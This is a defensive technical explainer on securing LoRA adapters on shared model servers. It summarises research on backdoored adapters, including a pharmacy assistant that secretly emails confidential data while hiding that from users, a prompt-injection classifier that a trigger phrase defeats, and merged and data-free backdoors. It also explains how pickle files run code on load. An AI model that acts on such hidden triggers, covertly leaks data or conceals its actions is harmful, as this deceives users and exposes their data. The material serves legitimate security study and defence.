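# Securing LoRA adapters on shared model servers: file formats, base-model binding, signing, testing and registry lookup

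## How LoRA adapters work and how one server runs many of them

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fits a large language model to a particular task or customer without changing the model's own weights. The weights are the billions of numbers, arranged in matrices, that determine what the model writes. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes all of its weights and so produces a second model as large as the first. LoRA instead trains a small set of additional weights. These weights and a short configuration file make up a LoRA adapter, and the original model is called the base model.

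Because adapters are much smaller than the base model, a company can keep one copy of the base model in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and apply a different adapter to each request. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a review of how companies deploy language models, describes installations with thousands of adapters over a single base model. This saves a great deal of hardware, but it also means that files from many authors alter the output of one running program. If the server applies a tampered adapter, or someone else's, to a customer's request, the customer may notice nothing odd in the reply.

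### The change to the weights

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method at Microsoft. Take one weight matrix W of the base model, with d rows and k columns. For this matrix the adapter holds two much narrower ones: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. Their product has the same shape as W, so the two can be added:

W' = W + (α/r)·B·A

The number r is the rank, which the adapter's author sets before training to a value far below d and k. The constant α (alpha) sets how strongly the adapter acts. A product of this kind can change a layer along at most r independent directions, however large the layer is. The method relies on the hypothesis that useful changes need few directions. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3 layers whose full rank was 12,288. Training starts with B at zero, so an untrained adapter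 does not change the base model.

A 4096 by 4096 layer has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for that layer has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers in each of its two matrices, A and B, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the layer's count. At two bytes per number, the adapter takes about 0.26 MB and the layer about 34 MB. Over a whole model the ratio can be smaller, because adapters often cover only some of the layers. With rank-4 adapters on only two kinds of attention matrix, Hu and colleagues cut the file stored for each version of GPT-3 from 350 GB to 35 MB. They calculate that a hundred adapted versions take 354 GB, including the base model, compared with 35 TB for a hundred fully fine-tuned copies.

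LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning, or better, on the four families of models that Hu and colleagues tested. An adapter file of a few megabytes can therefore change a model's behavior roughly as much as retraining it could, at least on tasks like theirs, so an operator has reason to examine an adapter as carefully as a new model.

### The files of an adapter

Most adapters use the file layout of PEFT, a fine-tuning library from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public repository of open models. According to Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format*, the library saves a weight file containing the matrices A and B, a configuration file called adapter_config.json, and a README, which is not needed to load the adapter. These files do not include the base model. The example adapter in Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* is for a model with 350 million parameters, and its weight file is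 6.3 MB.

Some authors add a tokenizer, which splits text into the numbered pieces (tokens) that a model processes, and a chat template, which defines how to join instructions and user messages into one text. Whether these files have any effect depends on the server. The table gives the behaviour of vLLM, a widely used open-source server, based on its source code.

| File | Contents | What vLLM does on loading the adapter |
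|---|---|---|
| adapter_config.json | Rank, alpha, the layers to adapt, the base model's name, other options | Reads it, but keeps only the fields it has a use for |
| adapter_model.safetensors | The matrices A and B | Reads it if present |
| adapter_model.bin or .pt | The same matrices in an older format | Reads it only if there is no safetensors file |
| Tokenizer and chat template | Rules for turning a conversation into tokens | Leaves them unread |
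| README.md | A description for people | Leaves it unread |

As of June 2026, vLLM's code discards some of the adapter's configuration fields, including the name of the base model. It requires the rank, alpha and the list of target layers, which are enough to do the arithmetic. vLLM also compares the layer names in the weight file with the layers it expects, and refuses the adapter if they don't match. This check catches an adapter made for a model with a different architecture, but not one made for a different model with the same architecture.

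The configuration file needs as much protection as the weights. With r = 16 and α = 32, the scaling factor α/r is 2. If the file marks the adapter as "rank-stabilised", a variant of LoRA, vLLM divides α by the square root of r instead, and the factor becomes 8. Someone who flips that true-or-false entry can therefore make the adapter act four times as strongly without changing the weight file.

Some adapters contain more than A and B, because PEFT lets an author store complete replacement layers alongside them. vLLM's June code rejected any adapter that had replacement layers, but its November 2026 loader accepts one such layer, for classification. The formula above does not limit the change that a replacement layer can make.

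vLLM builds the tokenizer from the server's own model settings, so an adapter trained with a special chat template will receive prompts in the server's usual format. The model will then likely perform somewhat worse than it did in its author's tests, with no error message to explain why. In *Adapter-aware chat_template*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user had several adapters, each trained with its own template, and had found no clear way to make TGI, a different server, switch adapter and template together.

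An adapter's files do not contain its name. PEFT removes the name when saving because, as Hugging Face explains, the name is arbitrary and the adapter works the same under any other. The link between a name and a set of files therefore exists only in the server's records or in a directory name, which anyone with write access can change.

### From merged weights to mixed batches

Originally, a server carried out the addition once and stored W'. The merged model runs as fast as the base model. To change tasks, the server subtracts the old adapter's product and adds the new one's. Hu and colleagues noted that a server using a merged model can apply only one adapter at a time, so it cannot easily handle requests for different tasks together.

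This is inefficient because the model generates one token per step, and a single request leaves most of the GPU idle. *Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) reports that a step took 11 milliseconds for one short request and 13 milliseconds for thirty-two processed together. For longer texts, the times were 17 and 34 milliseconds. Processing requests together, called batching, makes a shared server affordable, but merged adapters would limit each batch to requests for one tenant's adapter.

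Punica and a second system from the autumn of 2023, which Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, describe, are the origin of the present design. Both leave the adapter unmerged. If x is the row of numbers that stands for one token inside the model, then

xW' = xW + xAB

These papers write the layer's output as xW + xAB, with the row x first, which reverses the roles of A and B, and they leave out the scaling factor. The term xW uses the same matrix for every request, so the GPU computes it for the whole batch in one operation. The term xAB differs from adapter to adapter, but in the 4096 by 4096 layer it takes only 131,072 multiplications per token, against 16.8 million for xW.

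Chen and colleagues wrote a GPU routine for the second term. It groups the requests in a batch by adapter, shrinks each row to r numbers with the first matrix and expands it again with the second. They reported twelve times the throughput of the serving systems of that time, while adding 2 milliseconds of latency per token. To save GPU memory, Sheng and colleagues built a system that keeps all adapters in the machine's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the running batch needs. This let them serve thousands of adapters from one GPU, with up to four times the throughput of vLLM, whose support for LoRA was then rudimentary. Both comparisons are with 2023 software, so they don't show how large the gap is today.

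### One request, step by step

According to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*, the server lists its adapters beside the base model, and a client (the program that sends the request) picks one as it would any other model. For example, if an operator has installed an adapter for writing database queries under the name sql-lora, the client sends a prompt with "sql-lora" in the request's "model" field.

The server looks up the adapter's name. If it has already loaded the adapter, it passes the request to the scheduler. If the name is unknown, the outcome depends on settings such as whether the operator has enabled a resolver, which maps a name to a particular set of files. vLLM's resolvers can search a local directory or a remote store, and if several are enabled, the server uses the first adapter that any of them finds. vLLM's developers advise against loading adapters at run time in production unless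 the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

Next, the adapter has to be in GPU memory. *InfiniLoRA* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the server admits a request only if its adapter is already there or there is room to load it. Otherwise, the request waits in a queue. vLLM's *model manager* keeps one store of registered adapters and another of adapters active on the GPU. When either store is full, it removes the least recently used adapter. Chen and colleagues report that loading from main memory takes only about 2 milliseconds for adapters about 1% the size of the base model, compared with around 30 milliseconds for a single generation step.

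The server then batches the request with those of other customers, and perhaps with some for the plain base model. All of them pass through the same base weights, so the server has to track which adapter each row of numbers belongs to. Punica's routine does this with a list of positions that marks where one adapter's rows end and the next adapter's begin. A mistake in that list would apply one customer's adapter to another customer's text, and the multiplication would still run because the shapes match.

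Serving many adapters from one server is ordinary practice in 2026. vLLM processes requests for different adapters in parallel, up to a limit the operator sets. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which distributes requests across many GPU servers, does the same on top of vLLM. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, Dynamo's adapter support is experimental on a second engine, SGLang, and doesn't exist on a third, TensorRT-LLM. Adapters can come from a local disk, S3 cloud storage or Hugging Face. The client again names the adapter in the "model" field, matching its spelling and capitalization exactly.

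Engines still differ in what they accept. Batching servers reject adapters made by methods other than LoRA, a problem that *Scute* (2026) addresses. Converting such an adapter to LoRA can lower accuracy by up to 23 points with one of these methods, so an operator who converts a file should test the converted version. Optimisations can also change what runs. *LoRazor* (2026) describes a server that stops applying the adapter partway through a reply to save work. If the adapter was tested while applied to whole replies, the test covered something slightly different from what customers receive.

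### Who is involved

The operator runs the server, holds the base model and decides which adapters the server may load. A tenant is a customer or team that shares the server with others. It may submit adapters, use those approved for it and withdraw its own, but it should not be able to read or change anything that belongs to another tenant.

The adapter author is whoever trained the weights. This may be the tenant, a contractor or a stranger who published the files. The author is allowed to supply the adapter and describe how it was made, and needs no server access to do so. The client is a program that is allowed to send prompts and request an adapter by name. Its input is untrusted even when the tenant is honest, because the program may have a bug or be under an attacker's control. It has no legitimate reason to supply a file path or download address, or to make the server fetch anything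 new.

Real deployments blur these roles. The sample command in vLLM's documentation starts a server with an adapter taken directly from a public Hugging Face repository and identified only by name. This is convenient for a first trial, but in production it would let whoever controls that repository influence what the server's customers read. NVIDIA separates clients from operators at the network level. Requests arrive at a public front end, while commands to load or unload an adapter go to a separate port, which operators are supposed to keep on a trusted administrative network.

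### Digest, manifest, signature and registry

A digest is a short fingerprint of a file. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters, and changing any byte of the file gives a different number. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same SHA-256 digest. If a file's digest matches the one on record, the file hasn't changed, but the match doesn't show that the original file was good.

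An adapter consists of several files, so a digest of the weights alone is not enough, as the scaling factor example shows. A manifest lists every file with its digest, and the manifest's own digest identifies the complete adapter.

A signature links the digest to a person or an organisation. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the digest. A valid signature proves that someone holding the secret key signed exactly these files, but not that the signer examined them carefully or that the key hadn't been stolen.

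The registry is the operator's store of approved adapters, with one record for each version. A useful record holds at least the manifest's digest, the adapter's base model and the tenants who may use it. A public repository like Hugging Face's can't serve as the registry, because an adapter's author decides what is published under its name and can replace it later.

### Where harm can enter

The most direct attack is to put malicious code in the adapter file. The older .bin and .pt weight files use pickle, a Python format that can run commands when a program loads it, so an attacker can run code on the server before anyone sends a prompt.

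An adapter file with no code in it can still carry harmful behaviour in its weights. An author can train a backdoor into an adapter, so that it acts normally except when a certain phrase appears. The file's digest will match and its signature will be valid, because it is the file the author meant to deliver.

A server can also add an adapter to the wrong base model without any error. B·A is a correction to one particular W, and adding it to another matrix of the same size gives a model that nobody trained or tested. vLLM's documentation describes a related case for models that divide their layers into "experts". The operator must declare which of two layouts an adapter uses, and vLLM does not check the declaration. A wrong declaration loads the weights into the wrong places and produces garbage output, again with no error at load time.

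Last, a server can apply a sound adapter, on the right base model, to the wrong request. Two tenants may have chosen the same adapter name, someone may have replaced the files behind an existing name, or a client may request an adapter that belongs to another customer. Dynamo's exact name matching prevents none of these errors because it only checks that two strings are equal. A separate check has to establish that the tenant is allowed to use the adapter.

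## What a poisoned adapter can do

A backdoor's trigger, the input that sets it off, can be a fixed phrase or a whole topic. The server loads an adapter with a backdoor like any other. Its matrices A and B have the right shape, and if its author saves it as safetensors, a format that holds only a header and raw numbers, it contains no code.

An attacker usually builds a backdoored adapter by poisoning its training data with examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour. Researchers judge the result by three measures. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the behaviour. The false-trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it anyway. The third is the adapter's score on its intended task, which must stay roughly unchanged for the backdoor to escape notice.

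### An assistant that leaks confidential data

In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) wanted the smallest believable example of an adapter that acts against its user. He works at Origin, a company that sells software for monitoring what AI agents do on a computer, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. He chose Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an open model with half a billion parameters, as his base model because he could train it on his desktop in a few minutes.

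The adapter turns this model into an assistant for a pharmaceutical laboratory. The assistant can send email, search and save notes by writing requests in a fixed form, which the program around it carries out. Half of Kaplan's roughly 200 training examples are ordinary conversations about pharmacology. In the other half, the user mentions confidential drug data, and the model writes some private reasoning that a chat window may not display, emails the data to an outside address, and gives a helpful answer that doesn't mention the email.

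The trigger here is a topic, signalled by compound codes, laboratory measurements and the word "confidential". Researchers type these in their normal work, so the attacker never has to send a prompt. In Kaplan's published example, a user pastes in results for a compound and asks for help with a section of a report. The model first calls its email tool to send the compound's name, the measurements and the project's name to an address that nobody had typed, which it learned from the training examples. Kaplan invented all the data, and the email tool was a dummy that sent nothing.

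In September 2026 Red Hat, which sells a platform for running models, used Kaplan's code to reproduce the attack on a vLLM server. Its adapter has rank 16 and 8.8 million parameters, or 1.75% of the model's count, and takes up about 35 MB at four bytes per parameter. Training took six and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card. The data set had 270 examples, somewhat more than Kaplan reports, and 130 of them were poisoned. The other 140 taught the assistant to behave well: 55 general questions about pharmacology, 45 legitimate emails to colleagues, and 40 notes and small talk. Red Hat considers these just as important as the poisoned examples, because users would soon notice if the assistant stopped sending ordinary email.

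Red Hat then gave four prompts to the base model and the same four to the model with the adapter.

| Prompt | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Control: email a colleague about a meeting | No leak | No leak |
| Control: a public question | No leak | No leak |
| Trigger: write a report section from confidential results | No leak | Data emailed to the outside address |
| Trigger: a summary task | No leak | Data emailed to the outside address |

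The adapter caused the leak, since nothing else changed in the comparison. Its 35 MB were enough to encode a very specific behaviour. The model picked the right tool and the attacker's address and copied the actual figures from the prompt, and the visible reply didn't mention it.

Four prompts provide very little evidence of how reliably the backdoor works. A backdoor that worked on only half of all confidential prompts would still succeed on both trigger prompts one time in four, and an adapter that leaked on half of all harmless prompts would pass both controls just as often. With two successes in two attempts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 16% to 100%. Red Hat reports no repeated runs or larger test set. Kaplan, who lets visitors try the model in a browser, warns them that such a weak model may not perform consistently.

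The disguise isn't perfect either. When the user asked for help writing the report section, the base model offered a draft template, while the model with the adapter returned three terse notes about the data. A researcher might find that reply useless, even without suspecting anything. The attack also depends on the application, which has to hide the model's reasoning and send email without asking the user. If a client only displays text, the same adapter will still produce the email request, but no email will be sent.

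The weakness extends beyond one tiny model. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada, at the security firm AISLE, used LoRA to train a backdoor into five open models with different architectures. The models inserted malicious code when they worked on particular codebases and otherwise behaved normally.

### How little poisoned data is enough

Measured rates are available only for a simpler task. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to classify prompts as INJECTION or BENIGN. A prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A developer might place such a classifier in front of another model as a filter. If the filter has a backdoor, anyone who knows the trigger can get past it.

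The base model was Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct, and the clean training set had 546 labelled prompts. To poison the set, Lelle added copies of some of its injection examples, with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of each copy and the label changed to BENIGN. (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle then tested each adapter on 116 other prompts, 60 of which were injections.

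| Poisoned examples added | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 95.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 96.6% |
| 15 | 31.1% | 94.5% |
| 19 | 56.1% | 95.4% |
| 23 | 91.7% | 95.7% |
| 25 | 100% | 95.7% |
| 50 | 100% | 94.8% |

The rows for 15, 19 and 23 poisoned examples are averages over three training runs, and the others are single runs. Ten poisoned examples had no effect, while 23, which is 4.2% of the clean set's size, gave the attacker control in more than 90% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed. The clean adapter and the one with 50 poisoned examples differed by a single test prompt, so someone who checks only the advertised task would find them equally good.

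With 22 poisoned examples, in the middle of the range, the average success rate was 69%, but the standard deviation across the three runs was 22 percentage points. Lelle attributes much of this variation to which examples happened to be chosen for poisoning. The variation gives defenders little protection, because an attacker can test each adapter before publishing it and discard the failures.

Lelle also varied the base model, the adapter rank and the trigger. Five poisoned examples gave 58% success on a larger base model, Qwen 2.5 7B, but had no effect on the smaller one. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 53% of the time on adapters of rank 8 and 100% of the time on those of rank 16 and 32, while accuracy on clean prompts was about the same at every rank. Accepting only low-rank adapters would therefore make this attack harder but not prevent it. A second trigger, a made-up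 claim of administrator permission written mostly in common words, averaged 79% success.

All these figures come from a single-author preprint and one public data set, and the model only had to output one word. An attacker who wants a long sequence of actions, like Kaplan's email, may need more examples.

### What the trigger turns into

A backdoor may respond to more than the exact phrase its author used. Lelle put 42 different openings in front of the injection prompts to find out what the adapter had learned. On the Qwen model with 50 poisoned examples, it responded mainly to RFC citations. It had been expected to respond to any technical authority followed by a section number, since that is a compact rule. Citations of other RFCs with a section number triggered the backdoor 96% of the time, while citations of ISO, NIST and two other authorities in the same form triggered it 17% of the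 time. RFC citations without a section number triggered it 90% of the time, and a section number alone 5%.

The model had tied the behaviour to the token "RFC". A plausible reason is that every poisoned example contained this token and the clean examples rarely or never did, so the token alone separated the two groups. The model would then not have needed to use the number after it, or to learn that ISO and NIST publish similar documents. With only 20 poisoned examples, the original phrase worked twice as well as other RFC citations (53% against 26%), but with 25 the difference had almost disappeared. Lelle suspects that the model first memorises the phrase and later relies on the shorter cue, but has not confirmed this.

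The cue also depends on the base model. When Lelle trained adapters for Llama 3.2 1B on the same data, the cue was the first word, "per". In the two adapters that learned the backdoor well, openings that began with those three letters triggered it 84 to 90% of the time, compared with 6 to 10% for all other openings. Even the nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" worked, because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces, the first of which is the same "per". An ISO or NIST citation could also trigger the backdoor if it began with "per". A third Llama adapter, trained with the same number of poisoned examples, responded to its own trigger less than a third of the time.

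So a tester who knew an attacker had used an RFC citation would still not know which words to try on another base model. This is one difficulty that any backdoor test, including Lelle's own detectors, must overcome.

### One malicious adapter merged into many useful ones

In *LoRATK*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor inside a useful adapter, because few people would install an unknown author's adapter without a reason. An attacker trains one backdoor adapter, downloads popular adapters for many tasks, merges the backdoor into each and publishes the results. Merging combines the weights of two adapters by simple arithmetic and needs no further training.

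The backdoors in their experiments made a model drop its safety training, insult the user or refuse to answer. Merging two adapters that covered the same layers gave uneven results. Liu and colleagues found that the backdoor sits mainly in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, and hardly in the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another. When they removed the feed-forward part of one backdoor adapter, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. A backdoor adapter that covered only the feed-forward layers worked much better after merging. The table gives their averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the task score first and the attack success rate in brackets.

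| Method | Commonsense questions | Medical questions | Python programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful adapter, no backdoor | 87.5% | 65.0% | 43.7% |
| Useful adapter trained further on backdoor data | 41.3% (99.8%) | 23.6% (99.7%) | 10.6% (99.9%) |
| Simple merge | 85.9% (55.3%) | 60.2% (84.8%) | 18.6% (96.4%) |
| Merge with a feed-forward backdoor | 84.8% (95.8%) | 62.7% (98.0%) | 34.9% (99.6%) |

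Further training on the backdoor data ruined the useful adapter, so no one would want to install it. The feed-forward merge lowered scores by less than three points on the two sets of questions. On the commonsense set, the merged adapter still scored well above the base model's 70.4%, so a user would benefit from installing it. Its programming score fell by almost nine points, a drop that someone could notice by comparing it with the original adapter.

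Results on Mistral-7B-Instruct, with a different arrangement of triggers, were less consistent. The feed-forward merge succeeded 83% of the time on the commonsense tasks, and in programming it cut the task score from 34.3% to 19.7%. Liu and colleagues caution that other kinds of backdoor may not behave the same way.

The merge can leave an unusual combination of adapted layers, which a moderator could look for. Liu and colleagues therefore built a version with one of the most common combinations, and it did almost as well on Llama. So a normal-looking list of layers in the configuration file is no evidence that an adapter is clean.

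So the tenant who submits a poisoned adapter to a shared server may be one of its victims. The tenant may have downloaded the adapter in good faith, tried it on their own task and been satisfied with the results. A tenant who merges a downloaded adapter into their own could also unknowingly carry over its backdoor.

### Altering an adapter without its training data

In *LoRATK*, the attacker starts from a backdoor unrelated to the useful adapter's task. A more targeted attack would train the backdoor on the same kind of data as the original adapter, but adapter developers often keep that data private. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, December 2025) showed that an attacker can carry out such an attack without the original data.

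The researchers had a large language model write sample inputs for the adapter's task and used the adapter itself to generate the answers. They trained a heavily poisoned second adapter on this synthetic data, using between 330 and about 2,500 examples per adapter. They then blended it with the original, keeping more of the original's weights where they mattered most to the task. Apart from calls to a commercial model, the work ran on a single consumer graphics card. They tried the method on six adapters published by others.

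| Adapter's task | What the backdoor does | Task score before and after | Attack success | False triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | Labels malicious content as safe | 0.931 → 0.954 | 82.4% | 6.8% |
| General chat | Describes Joe Biden negatively | 0.830 → 0.816 | 78.2% | 34.5% |
| Masking personal data | Leaves the data visible | 0.957 → 0.963 | 76.6% | 18.2% |
| Medical advice | Recommends a certain brand of medicine | 0.649 → 0.643 | 67.1% | 33.8% |
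| Satirical news in Russian | Varies | 2.33 → 2.17 (lower is better) | 94.0% | 13.8% |
| Writing database queries | Varies | 0.936 → 0.931 | 94.5% | 25.8% |

Each adapter's task score uses a different measure, so scores can be compared only within a row. None of the six adapters got noticeably worse at its task, and three improved slightly. The altered copy would look like an equal substitute to a customer who already uses the original.

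The attack's weak point is its false-trigger rate. Chen, Sun and colleagues stress that their method cuts this rate by 50 to 70% compared with earlier attacks, which is true of most of their comparisons. Even so, a medical assistant that recommends the same brand in a third of the test conversations without a trigger would stand out to anyone who read a batch of its answers, though a patient who saw only one answer could not tell. The safety judge is more worrying. The unmodified adapter already gave the wrong label to 4.7% of the inputs without a trigger, so a rise to 6.8% would be hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

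An attacker who is less worried about discovery can raise the success rate. A more aggressive blend reached 96% on the safety judge and 94% on the chat adapter, but its false-trigger rates were 23% on the safety judge and 75% on the chat adapter.

Chen, Sun and colleagues also tested a simple merge for comparison, and it did badly on their adapters, with success rates from 21% on medical advice to 64% on general chat. In *LoRATK*, a similar merge averaged about 90% on the commonsense tasks. The two teams used different adapters, triggers and base models, and the gap between their results is a reason to doubt that any single percentage will apply to a new case. The experiments do show that the attack is possible and takes few resources. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of such attacks, points out that no institution reviews adapters before their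 authors publish them.

### Which tenants a bad adapter reaches

If two tenants share a server and only the first uses a poisoned adapter, the server adds the poisoned term xAB only to the first tenant's rows, even when both tenants' prompts are in the same batch. The base weights don't change, so a trigger in the second tenant's prompt has no effect.

A poisoned adapter acts only on the text of requests routed to it, including any documents and tool results that the application adds. Its weights do not change while the server runs, so it can't store one customer's prompt and repeat it to another. The server's design should also keep an active poisoned adapter from affecting requests that don't use it, but Red Hat did not test this, because it ran its base-model prompts before loading the adapter.

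A poisoned adapter affects only the requests that use it, but those requests can come from many tenants. If an operator offers a popular adapter to all its customers, a backdoor in it exposes everyone who selects it. An operator might also run an adapter like Lelle's classifier as a filter on all incoming prompts, including those from tenants who have never heard of it. Someone who knew the trigger could then get an injection past the filter and into any tenant's application.

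If the operator merges the adapter into the shared base model, the limit disappears, because every request then passes through the altered weights, whatever name the client gave. Kaplan notes that a person with write access to the machine can get the same effect by replacing the base weights or, on some servers, by putting a malicious adapter in front of a clean model. Replacing the files behind an existing adapter name would affect every tenant who uses that name. Mistakes inside the server, such as assigning a row to the wrong adapter or reusing stored results for the wrong customer, could also spread the harm to other tenants.

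A poisoned adapter can also do harm through the model's output, and an assistant that can send email or write to a database can damage anything those tools can reach. If two tenants' assistants write to the same database, a backdoor in one tenant's adapter can plant false records that the other tenant later reads, even if the server routes every request correctly. A backdoor could also make a model produce very long replies, which would take up places in the batch and slow down other customers, though none of the experiments above tested this.

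Malicious code in a pickle file runs with the permissions of the server process, so it could reach every tenant's data.

### Cases outside research

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case in which a backdoor in an adapter's weights harmed anyone outside an experiment. The real attacks on record used executable code. In May 2026, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described the one closest to an adapter attack, a Hugging Face repository called test-lora-weights. Its two weight files were pickles that, when loaded, ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers. They also collected environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and keys. Despite the repository's name, the attack didn't depend on any behaviour of a model.

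The security firm HiddenLayer (2026), in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository*, describes a copy of an OpenAI release whose loading script installed software that steals passwords and other data on Windows machines. The repository had over 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) documents a supposed language model that contained no real weights, only a 10.2 KB pickle that gave an attacker remote control of the machine. It had 108 downloads in three days, and none of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it. The news site heise online reports that other models on Hugging Face opened the same kind of remote-control connection.

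Kaplan looked for public evidence that any government supplies laboratories with ready-made backdoor adapters, and found none. This is weak reassurance, because a backdoor in the weights may leave only a biased answer or a wrong label, which its victim would probably put down to an ordinary mistake by the model. Malicious code, by contrast, leaves traces an investigator can find, such as a strange process or a connection to an unknown server.

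## Accepting only file formats that cannot run code

The weight files in the fake adapter test-lora-weights were pickles, which can run code when loaded, so the attack began as soon as victims loaded the adapter. An operator can prevent such attacks by accepting adapter weights only in the safetensors format and refusing pickled .bin and .pt files. This rule can be hard to apply because many older adapters exist only as .bin files, and some serving software loads them without a warning.

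### How loading a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, from a list of names to a trained model. Many objects have no simple written form, so pickle saves instructions for rebuilding them. A pickle file is therefore a small program. Python's pickle module runs it one instruction at a time and keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile where it adds and removes items at the top.

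One pickle instruction imports a function by name from any Python module on the computer, and another calls a function with arguments from the stack. Together they let the author of a file run nearly anything. The table shows the steps in a complete 29-byte pickle file that only prints the word "hello".

| Instruction in the file | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `c` builtins print | Imports the function print from the module builtins | print |
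| `(` | Puts down a marker | print, marker |
| `S` 'hello' | Adds a piece of text | print, marker, 'hello' |
| `t` | Packs everything above the marker into one group of arguments | print, ('hello') |
| `R` | Takes the function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts back the result | None |
| `.` | Stops and hands the top item to the program that loaded the file | (empty) |

The fifth instruction prints the word on the screen before the loading program has received anything. The program then receives None, Python's empty value. If it expected weights, it will probably stop with an error, but the function has already run. An attacker would replace print with os.system, which runs a text as an operating system command. The file could then rebuild a working set of weights, so that the adapter loads normally and the log shows no error.

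PyTorch, the library that most model software uses, can't simply forbid imports and calls, because harmless weight files need them too. One example is *lora_weights*, an ordinary-looking 16.8 MB adapter that SallySun published on Hugging Face as a .bin file. Hugging Face's website lists each pickle's imports, and this file has three: `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, a PyTorch function that assembles a matrix from stored numbers; `OrderedDict`, a container that pairs each matrix with its layer's name; and `FloatStorage`, which marks the raw data as four-byte numbers.

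### PyTorch's restricted loader

Programs read .bin and .pt files with PyTorch's function torch.load. Its option weights_only=True replaces the general pickle machine with a restricted one, which PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* imports as a separate module. The restricted machine accepts only the functions and types on a list of those that weight files need. It would stop with an error on builtins.print, which isn't on the list, instead of calling it. A program can add names to the list, and each addition gives whoever wrote the file another function or type to use.

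Before PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025, torch.load used ordinary pickle unless a program set weights_only=True. Version 2.6 made that setting the default. A program can still set weights_only=False, and the error message for a refused file lists this as a likely way to load it, with a warning that the file may then run code. Someone in a hurry may well do so despite the warning, so an operator should search every loading script for weights_only=False.

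A flaw disclosed in April 2025 showed that the restricted loader was not safe either. A malicious file could run commands on the machine even with weights_only=True (CVE-2025-32434). GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with the discovery and lists every release from 1.0.0 to 2.5.1 as affected and 2.6.0 as the first fixed version, but gives no technical details of the attack. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) lists the same versions and rates the severity 9.3 out of 10. As Zhou pointed out, people used weights_only=True because PyTorch's own documentation treated it as safe, so the flaw exposed users who had taken that precaution.

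In PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, torch.load is unsafe for untrusted files, however it is called. Versions 2.6.0 and later block this particular attack and use the restricted loader by default. The relevant version is the one in the running container, which may be older than the one on the operator's machine.

Even a patched version interprets instructions from a file someone else wrote. It is safe only if the interpreter has no mistakes and the list has no dangerous entries, and the 2025 flaw went unnoticed through many releases. A format without instructions leaves much less room for such mistakes.

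### What a safetensors file contains

According to the format description from Safetensors, the file has three parts in a fixed order:

- eight bytes that give the length of the header, as an unsigned whole number with the lowest byte first;
- the header itself, in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values;
- the raw numbers of all the matrices, one after another.

For each tensor (a matrix or similar block of numbers), the header holds a name, a number type, a shape and two offsets that mark where the tensor's data begins and ends. Both offsets are relative to the start of the raw data, not the start of the file.

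Take the matrix A of a rank-16 adapter for a layer of width 4096. It has 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers. In BF16, a common type that uses two bytes per number, these take up 131,072 bytes. If this is the only tensor in the file and its name is lora_A, the header reads:

```
{"lora_A":{"dtype":"BF16","shape":[16,4096],"data_offsets":[0,131072]}}
```

This text is 71 bytes long. The library adds a space to make it 72, a multiple of eight, and stores that length in the first eight bytes of the file. The data starts at byte 80, and the whole file has 8 + 72 + 131,072 = 131,152 bytes. If the file also held the matching matrix B, with 4096 rows and 16 columns, B's offsets would be 131072 and 262144.

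The names in a real adapter are longer, such as Hugging Face's example `base_model.model.encoder.layer.0.attention.self.query.lora_A.weight`. The header may also contain a block of text called `__metadata__`, in which an author can write anything. The parser only stores this text.

None of these parts can specify a function to call, so a parser only has to read numbers and text and check that they are consistent. The table lists the main checks in *tensor.rs* from version 0.7.0 of the Safetensors library.

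| Check | What fails it |
|---|---|
| The header is no longer than 100,000,000 bytes | A header so large that reading it could exhaust memory |
| The header ends inside the file | A truncated file or a false length |
| The header is valid UTF-8 text and valid JSON, with the expected fields | Most files of any other kind |
| The first tensor starts at offset 0 and each later one starts where the one before it ended | Gaps and overlaps |
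| Multiplying out the shape gives a number the computer can represent | Absurd dimensions |
| The distance between a tensor's offsets equals its shape times the size of its number type | A tensor with too much or too little data |
| The last tensor ends at the last byte of the file | Extra data at the end |

The check on multiplication guards against integer overflow, an old method of attack. A tensor of 2^33 by 2^31 numbers has 2^64 entries, one more than the largest unsigned 64-bit integer, so unchecked multiplication wraps around to zero. A program could then treat an enormous tensor as needing no data. The library's parser detects the overflow and rejects the file.

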